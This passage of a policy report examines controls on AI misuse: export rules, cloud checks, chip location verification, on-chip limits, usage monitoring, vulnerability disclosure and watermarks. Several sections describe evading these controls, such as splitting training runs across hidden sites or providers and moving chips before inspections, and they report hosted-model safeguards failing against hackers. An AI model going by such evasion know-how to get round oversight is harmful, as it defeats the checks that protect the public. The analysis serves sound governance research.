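Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has covered part of the rental gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that exporters need a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed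 in TFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 990 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so the limit works out to:

12,000,000 ÷ (990 × 16) ≈ 760 H100s

The rule adds together the compute of data centres that work as a single system, so a provider cannot avoid it by dividing chips between linked buildings. Data centres that already supplied this much compute have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

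The stated aim of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is to make it harder for companies from these countries to train advanced models. The size of the limit fits that aim, since 760 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need just over a year to do 10^25 FLOP of training. Ten V100s come to about 20,000 TPP, one six-hundredth of the limit. A fraudster in a country without an embargo could rent any number of chips without triggering this part of the rule.

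### Customer checks and records at cloud providers

Cloud providers have more information than export officials because they control the chips while customers use them. According to Ansari, they already record the type of chip, hours of use, network connections, power draw and data traffic. In one set of tests, software used such records to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested how well this works when customers disguise what they are doing.

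Providers can also check who their customers are. Ansari describes a proposal in which a provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reached set fractions of a legal threshold. A customer could still divide the work between providers, so providers would have to share information.

Executive Order 14110, since revoked, included identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. The November 2026 rule requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on direct or indirect owners in the embargoed countries. That helps to uncover a Chinese parent company behind a foreign subsidiary, but does little to identify a botnet operator who rents one chip under an ordinary name.

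A provider that identifies a misuser can suspend the account, and Ansari rates this kind of access control as already deployable. But it does not work on customers who move to a less regulated country or people who own their machines.

### Chip location checks

A location check tests whether a chip is where its owner claims. A trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, which gives an upper limit on the distance:

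greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip's answer arrives in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Answers to several servers narrow down its location. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Ansari also rates the software version as feasible in the near term.

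No American law required such checks at the start of December 2026. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a security mechanism on exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The department could choose location signals or periodic inspections. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips first.

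Congress was considering the bill as part of the annual defence bill. In early December, Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to pass chip export legislation, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

The industry disagrees about whether the checks would work. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that it could meet them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the outlet's request for comment.

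Even a perfect location check reveals only where a chip is. It could expose chips smuggled to China, but it would not detect someone in an approved country using a chip to write fraudulent emails.

### On-chip limits

A chip could also enforce rules itself. In one design that Ansari describes, thousands of small circuits spread across the chip each hold an allowance of computing work. The allowance falls as the chip runs, and the chip stops working properly unless a regulator renews the allowance. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use under 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. In another design, a chip whose licence expires drops to 1% of its normal speed.

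These limits could make a stolen or smuggled chip useless. They could also cap the total work a chip does, but generating a fraudulent email would count the same as generating a genuine one. A related proposal would slow communication between chips outside an approved group. That would hinder training a large model on many chips but not running a small model on one.

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to reach enough chips. If work began in December 2026, enough chips would have them between mid-2032 and late 2034. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, adds that manufacturers cannot fit the mechanisms to existing chips that lack suitable built-in software, so many chips in use today would never have them.

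### How low would a limit have to go?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements. Three of them set a computing speed above which a regulator would monitor or license a group of chips. The lowest is the speed of 16 H100s, in the agreement that researchers at MIRI drafted.

Nvidia rates the V100 at up to 125 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, about nine times its speed in the 32-bit arithmetic used for earlier estimates. Ten of them reach up to 1,250 TFLOP/s, about the speed of 1.3 H100s. The table compares this with the proposed limits, the November 2026 rule and the limit in Executive Order 14110, all converted to 16-bit speed.

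| Limit or machine | Speed (TFLOP/s) | Equivalent in H100s | Multiple of ten V100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, reporting of clusters (revoked) | 100,000,000 | 101,000 | 80,000 |
| Highest of the three proposals | 1,000,000 | 1,010 | 800 |
| US rule of November 2026 | 750,000 | 760 | 600 |
| Middle proposal | 100,000 | 101 | 80 |
| MIRI's proposal | 15,840 | 16 | 13 |
| Ten V100s | 1,250 | 1.3 | 1 |
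| One RTX 5090 gaming card | 210 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| One V100 | 125 | 0.13 | 0.1 |

MIRI's limit comes closer to covering ten V100s when they are compared by memory bandwidth. Together they can read about 9,000 GB per second, as much as 2.7 H100s, so the limit is six times too high to cover them instead of 13 times.

Lowering the limit to ten V100s would still not be enough. Most of the estimated range for each campaign fits on a single V100, and most of the campaigns are easy to split across separate machines. The limit would therefore have to apply to individual chips and be set below 125 TFLOP/s, which would also cover high-end gaming cards.

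Even that would not stop the botnet. With a 7-billion-parameter model, writing the 65,000 posts and reading the prompts takes about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. Spread over two weeks, the average speed is:

2 × 10^17 ÷ 1.2 million seconds ≈ 0.17 TFLOP/s

This speed is almost 100,000 times lower than MIRI's limit and a sixth of the speed of the example desktop in the first section. A speed limit low enough to prevent this campaign would also prohibit ordinary home computers.

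### Registering home computers

Manufacturers sell roughly 30 to 40 million desktop graphics cards a year. If owners keep them for five years on average, about 150 to 200 million are in use. Some are slow, but most could probably run a 7-billion-parameter model, which needs only 3.5 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter. The example desktop can write the botnet's posts in four days without a graphics card, so a complete register would also have to include more than a billion ordinary computers.

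Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, and Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. A register of those chips would mostly involve a small number of large companies, whereas a register of gaming cards would involve over a hundred million people.

If the administrative cost of registration were $5 per device, registering 175 million cards would cost $875 million, and registering a billion computers would cost $5 billion. Officials would also have to update the register whenever somebody sold a used card or gave one away. The owners, nearly all of them gamers, designers or office workers, would give their names and addresses to a database that could leak.

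These measures would show who owned a machine, but not what they did with it. To find the fraudsters, officials would need software on every computer to report which models people ran or what they wrote. Such monitoring would be an extreme case of the increasingly intrusive controls that Helen Toner warns against.

The main proposals do not call for controls at this small scale. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis, and Rahman points out that ordinary research workstations would fall well below the limits he recommends.

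### Can these controls find large training runs?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into tracking newly made chips, monitoring chips that regulators know about, and finding chips that owners have hidden. They argue that the first two remain feasible when the limit is low, because only a few companies can make advanced chips and inspectors can monitor each chip separately. Finding hidden chips becomes much harder as the site gets smaller.

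A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building's size and visible from space. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

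Satellites can miss sites that matter for training. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 1,000 H100s could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in under ten months. Regulators would have to find such a site from sales records, informants or a chip register.

A developer who rents cloud chips could try to stay below a compute threshold by splitting one training run into several smaller jobs. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to detect this. The cloud provider would measure each job's total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines, and count the job as possible training if any of these is high enough. The provider would then add together a customer's possible training jobs if they run one after another or exchange a lot of data. If the combined total passes the threshold, an inspector would investigate.

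The threshold for a single job has to be much lower than the legal one, or a training run split into smaller jobs would go unnoticed. Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24 operations for a legal threshold of 10^26. They reason that a developer can add fake activity to disguise a job but cannot remove the computation that training requires.

The method assumes that fewer than ten providers can support the largest training runs, that they check their customers' identities, and that they report large jobs to each other or to a regulator. It also assumes that the developer wants to finish within about 18 months. Because the method adds up jobs by customer, it can combine several accounts only if the identity checks reveal a common owner. Seferis and Fist support the method by reasoning through each scenario and did not test it in an experiment. They accept that it would fail if the parts of a training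 run could work almost independently.

**Training across hidden sites.** Developers who own their chips have no cloud provider watching them. Rahman, who works at MIRI, simulated a developer who trains one model over ordinary internet connections across many sites, each below the 16-H100 limit. At the scale of the EU's threshold, this costs about three times as much as training in one place. The last column of the table gives the amount of efficient, single-site training that would produce an equally good model.

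| Threshold | Cost of the hardware | Equivalent single-site training |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's proposed ban, 10^24 FLOP | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| EU AI Act, 10^25 FLOP | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| California's SB 53, 10^26 operations | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

Rahman concludes that developers could exceed every existing or proposed threshold this way and produce models as capable as today's best. The table gives weaker support for the claim about capability. Small sites have little memory, so developers using them would have to train small models on far more data than is efficient. A developer who spent $3.8 billion to exceed California's threshold would get a model about as capable as one normally trained with a fifth as much compute.

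The costs also assume a run of about two years. Rahman writes that six-month runs would still exceed the thresholds by wide margins, but the cheapest arrangements in his results only just reach them in two years. Finishing those in six months would take at least four times as many chips, which would raise the lowest cost from $1.6 million to about $6.5 million.

Nobody has tried this at the scale he simulated. The largest published run of this kind trained a 72-billion-parameter model with 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below all three thresholds. But the method worked for a much larger model than those Seferis and Fist had considered, which had up to one billion parameters. This makes the case in which their detection method fails more plausible, although the parts of such a run still have to exchange data.

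Rahman recommends a chip register with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and a limit on memory as well as speed. The memory limit would be 1,280 GB, the amount in 16 H100s. In the simulation, this limit raised the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP by about half and required roughly five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, which would give inspectors and informants more chances to detect them. Rahman expects whistleblowing to work well against private developers but poorly against governments.

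These methods are designed to detect activity that needs many chips for months. Even the most compute-intensive misuse in the earlier sections, building one Firefox exploit, takes at most 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP. The threshold that Seferis and Fist suggest for possible training, 10^24 FLOP, is about 6,000 times higher.

### Monitoring how people use models

If a regulator cannot recognise misuse from the chips, the company that runs the model may recognise it from the conversation. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of finished models. Fifteen have a technical foundation that at least one major provider already uses, according to documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. They include:

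- counting the tokens in each request
- linking requests to an identified account
- filtering what the model writes
- limiting how fast a customer can send requests
- suspending a customer's access

The other five are less developed. Providers could classify jobs by which parts of a model they activate, for example, but none offers this to customers. Cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer still needs years of research.

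A high rating means only that the technical foundation exists, not that a regulator could rely on the results. Ansari separately assessed output filtering against twelve combinations of attackers' roles and abilities, and judged it adequate in two, partly adequate in five and inadequate in five. None of the twenty mechanisms was adequate against a technically strong government that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards inside a model, although controls on the account can survive.

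In Ansari's small reliability check, a second person rated seven of the twenty mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. The second person rated the other two, signing agents' actions and monitoring models' reasoning, one step lower. Both are among the fifteen, so using the lower ratings would reduce the count to thirteen. The agreement score, adjusted for chance, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted for less than large ones and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally (1 is perfect agreement).

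Providers also keep records for only a limited time. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can have their content excluded. Google keeps such logs for 90 days under its standard terms. Either period would cover a two-week botnet, but if a theft took months to prepare, the earliest conversations might be gone by the time anyone investigated.

All the ratings apply to commercial providers, and Ansari treats models that people run on their own hardware as outside their coverage.

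### Where do misusers run their models?

How much provider controls can achieve depends on the share of misuse that passes through hosted services, which cannot be determined from the threat reports published so far. OpenAI's report on two clusters of accounts and Anthropic's report on the operations it disrupted describe misuse of the companies' own services. If there were 600 campaigns on hosted models and 400 on private machines, and the hosts caught half of theirs, their reports would describe 300 campaigns. If all 600 hosted campaigns then moved to private machines, the reports would describe none, and misuse would seem to have stopped even though all 1,000 campaigns were continuing.

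The hacker whose 200 session logs contained plans for a cryptocurrency scam used Gemini CLI, a tool connected to Google's hosted models, even though planning a scam takes very little compute and a small private model might have been enough. Hosted models are more capable and need no setup, and some criminals evidently accept the risk of losing their accounts.

Researchers found that the attackers who targeted Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. This does not show where the model ran, because open-source agent software can send requests to a hosted model. In the Binance theft, the hackers hijacked the exchange's own AI tool. A customer check on that tool's account would have identified Binance, the victim.

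Researchers could get a less biased estimate by starting from a sample of frauds and break-ins reported by victims, then tracing which model the attackers used and who hosted it. This would often be difficult, because a fraudulent email usually contains no record of the model that wrote it.

Attackers may also move when providers become stricter:

share of campaigns stopped = share on hosted models × share detected × share that then give up

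If 80% of campaigns use hosted models, providers detect half of those campaigns, and half of the detected operators give up, the controls stop 20% of all campaigns. Operators of text campaigns have little reason to give up, since a small open-weight model can do the same work on a home computer. An attacker who needs a model as capable as GLM-5.3 has fewer alternatives.

### Hosted models, rented servers and private machines

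Companies that host AI models can detect and act on misuse of any size, because they can see the text and the account, but only if they monitor use. No provider's safeguards stopped Epoch AI's researchers from using GLM-5.3 to build working Firefox exploits. Several companies can host the same open-weight model, so an attacker can choose the one that checks least. Rules that applied to every host in a country would narrow that choice, though attackers could still use foreign hosts.

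A company that rents out large servers knows who the customer is, which chips they use and for how long, but it normally doesn't see the text going into and out of the model. It can refuse a customer on a sanctions list or close an account after a complaint, but it can't reliably tell an attacker's coding agent from a programmer's. A limit on the memory of a server would reach some of the largest open-weight models. At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro needs 1,500 GB, the memory of 19 H100s, so any machine that could hold it, rented or owned, would exceed the 1,280 GB limit that Rahman proposes. GLM-5.3 needs 377 GB, which fits on five H100s, so a server running it could be used to build the Firefox exploits and still be below the limit.

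None of the four controls on chips and cloud services can reach misuse on privately owned small machines. No cloud provider is involved to check the user, and the chips are too slow or too old for export rules and have no meter. Location checks would not help even on newer cards, because the owners are usually allowed to have them. A government could stop sales of new cards to particular people or countries, but they could still buy second-hand.

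## How can defenders respond when attacks are cheap?

Defenders can use the same low-compute models as attackers to find flaws in their software, but they also have to fix what they find, which takes much longer. By November 2026, Anthropic's models had found about 38,000 possible flaws in open-source software, and its maintainers had released fixes for 629 of them. Other defences don't involve AI. For example, a company that phones a supplier to confirm new bank details can stop a fraudulent payment, however much compute the attacker used to write the email requesting the change.

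### When do cheap models favour the defender?

Cheap models help defenders most before a program is released. Developers have the source code, can scan it as often as they like, and can remove flaws before anyone uses the program. An attacker who scans the released version with the same model will then find few flaws.

Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws, and any scan with a certain model has a 90% chance of finding each one. If the developer runs k scans and fixes everything they find, the chance that an attacker's single scan finds at least one remaining flaw is:

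1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.1^k)^20

That is 85% after one scan by the developer, 17% after two and 2% after three. Low prices let the developer afford the extra scans. The calculation assumes that each scan has an independent chance of finding each flaw. But a model may miss the same flaw every time, and an attacker with a better model could then find it.

Once a fix is released, the attacker's position improves because every user has to install it. In a company with 1,000 computers, a fix that reaches 99% of them leaves ten exposed, and an attacker may need only one. The fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. They used to need weeks to exploit that information. The WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used.

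AI can now turn a published software fix into an exploit within hours. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview built its first exploit from a published Firefox fix in just under an hour. The fixes tested had been public for a median of 19 days before the browser update containing them was released. The model also built exploits for 8 of 21 Windows flaws without seeing the source code. Microsoft's Autopatch service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of an organisation's devices, and forces a restart only on day 11.

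These exploits are not complete attacks. Xiao and colleagues tested only the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, and the Windows exploits require an attacker to already have an account on the machine. An attacker also has to find targets and avoid detection.

Faster updates give attackers less time to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. Mozilla has moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. If fixes become ready at an even rate, their average wait for release falls from about 15 days to 3.5. That is still longer than the 12 hours GLM-5.3 needed for its fastest Firefox exploit, but it cuts the time in which an attacker could use one by about three-quarters. Developers can also prevent whole classes of flaw by rewriting important components in programming languages that rule out common memory errors. Neither measure does much to protect medical devices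 and factory equipment that their owners can update only during planned maintenance.

### Giving defenders the strongest models first

If a developer gives defenders a new model first, they can look for flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. Anthropic has done this since 7 April 2026 through Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. It also had a Cyber Verification Program for individual security professionals. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the two became a single scheme with three levels of access in October.

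OpenAI has a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which loosens restrictions for security professionals who verify their identity. In June it announced Patch the Planet, a project with the security company Trail of Bits to improve open-source software.

Anthropic (2026) publishes counts for the open-source part of its work:

| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
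| Reviewed by outside security companies | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those companies | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in a released version | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Some of these are probably false alarms, because Anthropic reported 3,225 of them directly, without outside review. Even so, Anthropic says that the speed of human review limits progress, and that it has not yet reported many of the flaws its partners have confirmed.

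The number of unfixed flaws is also growing. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes totals of 1,596 flaws reported and 97 fixed as of 22 May. Between then and 2 November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to work through the 4,458 unfixed reports, even if no more arrived. Some of those reports will need no fix, because the flaw is harmless or doesn't exist.

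VulnCheck judges the results more harshly. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. The ledger lists another 4,866 as reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, the count of 629 includes every released fix Anthropic knows of, while the count of 217 includes only ledger entries marked "fixed". VulnCheck's figure of 15 new fixes in two months may therefore partly reflect an outdated ledger. Neither the 629 nor the 217 includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model, so each has a commercial reason to prefer its own count.

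The quality of the reports matters too, because maintainers have to check each one. The outside companies reviewed 17% of the findings and judged 94% of those to be real, including some bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. But VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, the data-transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. Cornelißen also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

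Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a response to the shortage of reviewers. Projects that sign up receive free scans, and their maintainers sort the findings themselves. Maintainers get reports faster this way, but they have to check the findings as well as write the fixes.

Organisations that control their own software seem to fix flaws faster. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). Many of these may be minor, so the number isn't directly comparable with the 629 open-source fixes. Notable organisations are also disclosing more flaws. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counts about 1,300 serious ones in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview.

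A slow fix is riskier than it used to be, because different people using AI increasingly find the same flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives this as the reason for publishing flaws sooner. From 1 January 2027, maintainers will normally have 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before Anthropic publishes it, and 45 days for other flaws. Anthropic will allow longer for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and will suggest a fix where it can. The shorter deadline will put pressure on slow maintainers, but if they still can't keep up, attackers will learn about more unfixed flaws.

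### Do defenders need the strongest models?

Phil Venables, a former head of security at Google Cloud, says most companies can start with older and cheaper models. In Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*, he says that companies without access to Mythos Preview ran ordinary models on their own code and still "found a ton of vulnerabilities". AISLE, which combines several models, found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, while Mythos Preview found one. That comparison doesn't show how much effort went into each search. Semgrep's tests also found that a very cheap model can miss most of the flaws in a program.

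The number of confirmed flaws that get fixed may matter more than the strength of the model. Cornelißen's small AI-based scanning project reported 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects, after checking each one and preparing evidence that the maintainer could reproduce. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the flaws. This rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because Cornelißen selected far fewer projects, but a maintainer with good evidence has less work to do before writing a fix.

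Finding software flaws also addresses only part of the problem. Axios cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, in which at least one in five incidents affected a company with fewer than 1,000 employees. Only about a quarter of those incidents involved a software vulnerability. Preventing the others would have required different protection, such as tighter control over who can log in.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

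Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a way to plan defences for a time when many people have a dangerous capability. They leave aside which models exist and who has them, and ask how society could reduce the damage. There are three points at which to act:

- Avoidance makes the harmful use more difficult or more costly to attempt.
- Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed.
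- Remedy limits the damage from an attempt that succeeds.

The table applies this to the 2015 fraud against Ubiquiti and to WannaCry, which disrupted hospitals in England. Both happened before today's language models, but AI could make similar attacks cheaper.

| | Payment fraud against a company | Ransomware in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | The company keeps finance staff's contact details private. Genuine suppliers find them harder to reach. | Police shut down the criminals' servers. Taxpayers fund repeated operations. |
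| Defend | Finance staff confirm new bank details by phone. Each check takes a few minutes. | IT staff install updates and isolate machines that can't take them. Some equipment is briefly out of use. |
| Remedy | The company alerts its bank, and police try to freeze the money. The company bears what they can't recover. | Staff restore data from backups and work on paper meanwhile. The hospital pays for spare systems and practice. |

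Police action can interrupt criminals, but often only for a while. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes Operation Endgame, an international effort that recently took down 106 servers and domains belonging to a network that spread malicious software. Two of the networks it had disrupted earlier came back, Bumblebee within five months and SystemBC within three. The operations still slowed the criminals down and made them more suspicious of one another.

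Phone confirmation protects against both fraudulent emails and cloned voices, provided that the employee dials a number already on file. Suppose a company receives 2,000 new or changed payment requests a year, and each check takes ten minutes of an employee's time at $40 an hour. The yearly cost is about $13,300. If the checks stop nine in ten frauds, and a successful fraud costs $46 million, they pay for themselves when:

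yearly chance of such a fraud > 13,300 ÷ (0.9 × 46 million) ≈ 0.03%

The checks can also make attacks unprofitable. In the earlier example of email fraud, criminals needed a success rate of about 1% to make a profit. If 5% of attempts would normally succeed, stopping nine in ten of those cuts the rate to 0.5%, which is too low for the fraud to be profitable.

Training employees to recognise phishing seems to help much less. A 2025 study of more than 19,500 staff at UC San Diego Health, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, found that training lowered the rate at which they fell for simulated phishing emails by only 1.7%. A rule about confirming payments doesn't depend on employees noticing that an email is fake.

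Remedies work best when the victim acts quickly. Ubiquiti told investors in August 2015 that it had recovered $8.1 million of the money and expected to recover another $6.8 million. The FBI's Internet Crime Report for 2023 says its recovery team froze 71% of the money at stake in the cases it took on ($538 million of $758 million). But email fraud against businesses cost victims $2.9 billion that year, so most losses were never brought to the team or could not be recovered.

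UK hospitals had almost two months to install Microsoft's fix before WannaCry struck. The UK government later estimated that the attack cost the health service £92 million. But hospitals can't restart every machine at once, and some scanners run software that only the manufacturer may change. Releasing updates faster won't protect these machines, so hospitals need to put them on a separate network and keep backups.

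### Checks at banks and DNA suppliers

Banks can give victims more time. Since October 2024, British law has let banks hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The delay can stop a fraud even after it has deceived the victim.

Holding suspicious payments mainly delays honest customers. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, 100 of them fraudulent. It holds the 5,000 most suspicious, which include 60 of the frauds. The bank then delays 4,940 legitimate payments to give 60 victims time to reconsider. Holding every payment would catch more fraud but make the bank useless for urgent purchases. A hold also achieves nothing if the victim still believes the scammer's story three days later.

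Companies that make DNA to order can apply a similar check by comparing each order with known dangerous sequences and verifying the customer before sending anything. Puri recommends safeguards of this kind for the materials that attacks require. Suppliers' staff have to spend time reviewing flagged orders, and legitimate researchers may have to wait.

AI can also weaken the screening of DNA orders by changing a dangerous sequence until the software no longer recognises it. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues found such gaps in screening software and worked with its developers to improve it. The updated programs caught about 97% of the altered sequences that were most likely to work as the originals do. The study didn't measure how often real customers attempt such orders. If even a few DNA suppliers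 don't screen, an attacker can order from them.

### Watermarks, filters and detectors

A watermark is a hidden pattern that shows that AI produced a text, image or recording. Puri cites a design for text by Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023). As the model writes, a secret rule divides the possible next tokens into two groups, and the model slightly favours one of them. Someone who knows the rule can then count the favoured tokens. If each group contains half the vocabulary, ordinary text of T tokens should have about T ÷ 2 of them, and the evidence for a watermark is:

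z = (favoured tokens − T ÷ 2) ÷ √(T ÷ 4)

A 75-token post with 53 favoured tokens has a z-score of about 3.6. Human writing would contain that many by chance about once in 3,700 posts, so a platform that checked ten million human posts would wrongly flag about 2,700. A 300-token email with the same proportion has a z-score of about 7, and false alarms practically disappear. Watermarks are therefore least reliable on short posts like those of the Brexit botnet.

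Watermarks depend on the attacker's choice of model. A company can add a watermark to everything its hosted service writes, but someone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out, so a missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

Content filters have the same weakness. The Next Web describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that the testers couldn't finish the hacking part. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3's safeguards failed in most of their tests, although Anthropic competes with the model's developer. Even strong safeguards on a hosted service don't apply to a downloaded copy whose owner has removed them.

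Filters on hosted models can also fail. Uren describes a hacker in Ethiopia who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The two models together flagged only ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren argues that nobody can tell criminal hacking from an authorised security test without knowing the user's purpose. Providers therefore have reason to check customers' identities as well as their requests, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for security professionals.

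Detectors look for signs of AI in material that carries no watermark, so they don't need the attacker's cooperation. But attackers can change models or adjust their output, and Puri compares this to the decades-long contest between spam and spam filters. When misuse is rare, many alarms will also be false, as with a compute limit, so it is better to use a detector to trigger warnings than to block messages automatically.

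A filter on the recipient's side works wherever the attacker runs the model. An email provider can block messages that link to a known fraudulent site whether a person, a chatbot or a private model wrote them. Senders can also prove that a message is genuine. A bank, for example, can attach a digital signature that a fraudster can't forge without the bank's secret key. This protects people only if their software checks the signature and they distrust messages that lack one.

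### Delaying the release of open weights

In August 2026, Z.ai said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Axios reports that Z.ai first gave selected security partners access in controlled conditions, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Z.ai said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity.

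Two weeks is short compared with the time fixes take. Suppose 10% of the vulnerable computers still without a fix receive it each week:

share still exposed = 0.9^weeks

After two weeks, 81% are still exposed, compared with only about 10% after about five months, the time between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. The two-week delay may have helped Z.ai's partners protect their own systems, but it was shorter than the 19 days that a typical Firefox fix in Anthropic's test had waited for release.

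No serious attack had been publicly linked to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its weights were released. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. But the lack of known attacks is limited evidence of safety, because investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, and attacks may take months to appear.

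Defenders benefit from open weights because they can examine confidential code or the traces of a break-in on their own machines, without sending the data to another company. When Hugging Face investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, safeguards on American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. A downloaded model also stays available whatever a government orders, unlike the two models that Anthropic had to withdraw in June.

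Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose releasing models in stages. A developer would make the weights public only when there was credible evidence that it could manage the risks, and less dangerous models could be open from the start. They point out that developers have no common standard, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Z.ai's two-week wait would have achieved nothing if a competitor had released an equally capable model in the meantime.

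### Is it already too late to restrict access?

In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. Uren takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep these AI abilities from criminals. He agrees and calls the attempt "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to focus on better security instead of export bans and strict safeguards.

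Events have supported his forecast. He accepted at the time that open-weight models couldn't carry out a fully automated campaign on request, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have since come much closer, despite the restrictions on American models.

But a restriction can be useful even if it eventually fails. Heim and Pilz argue that leading developers can use their advantage to build defensive tools. Glasswing's partners, for example, worked on their software for months before an open-weight model could do similar work. Uren's own example also partly supports keeping attackers on hosted models, because a provider can improve its filters and close an account after a failure.

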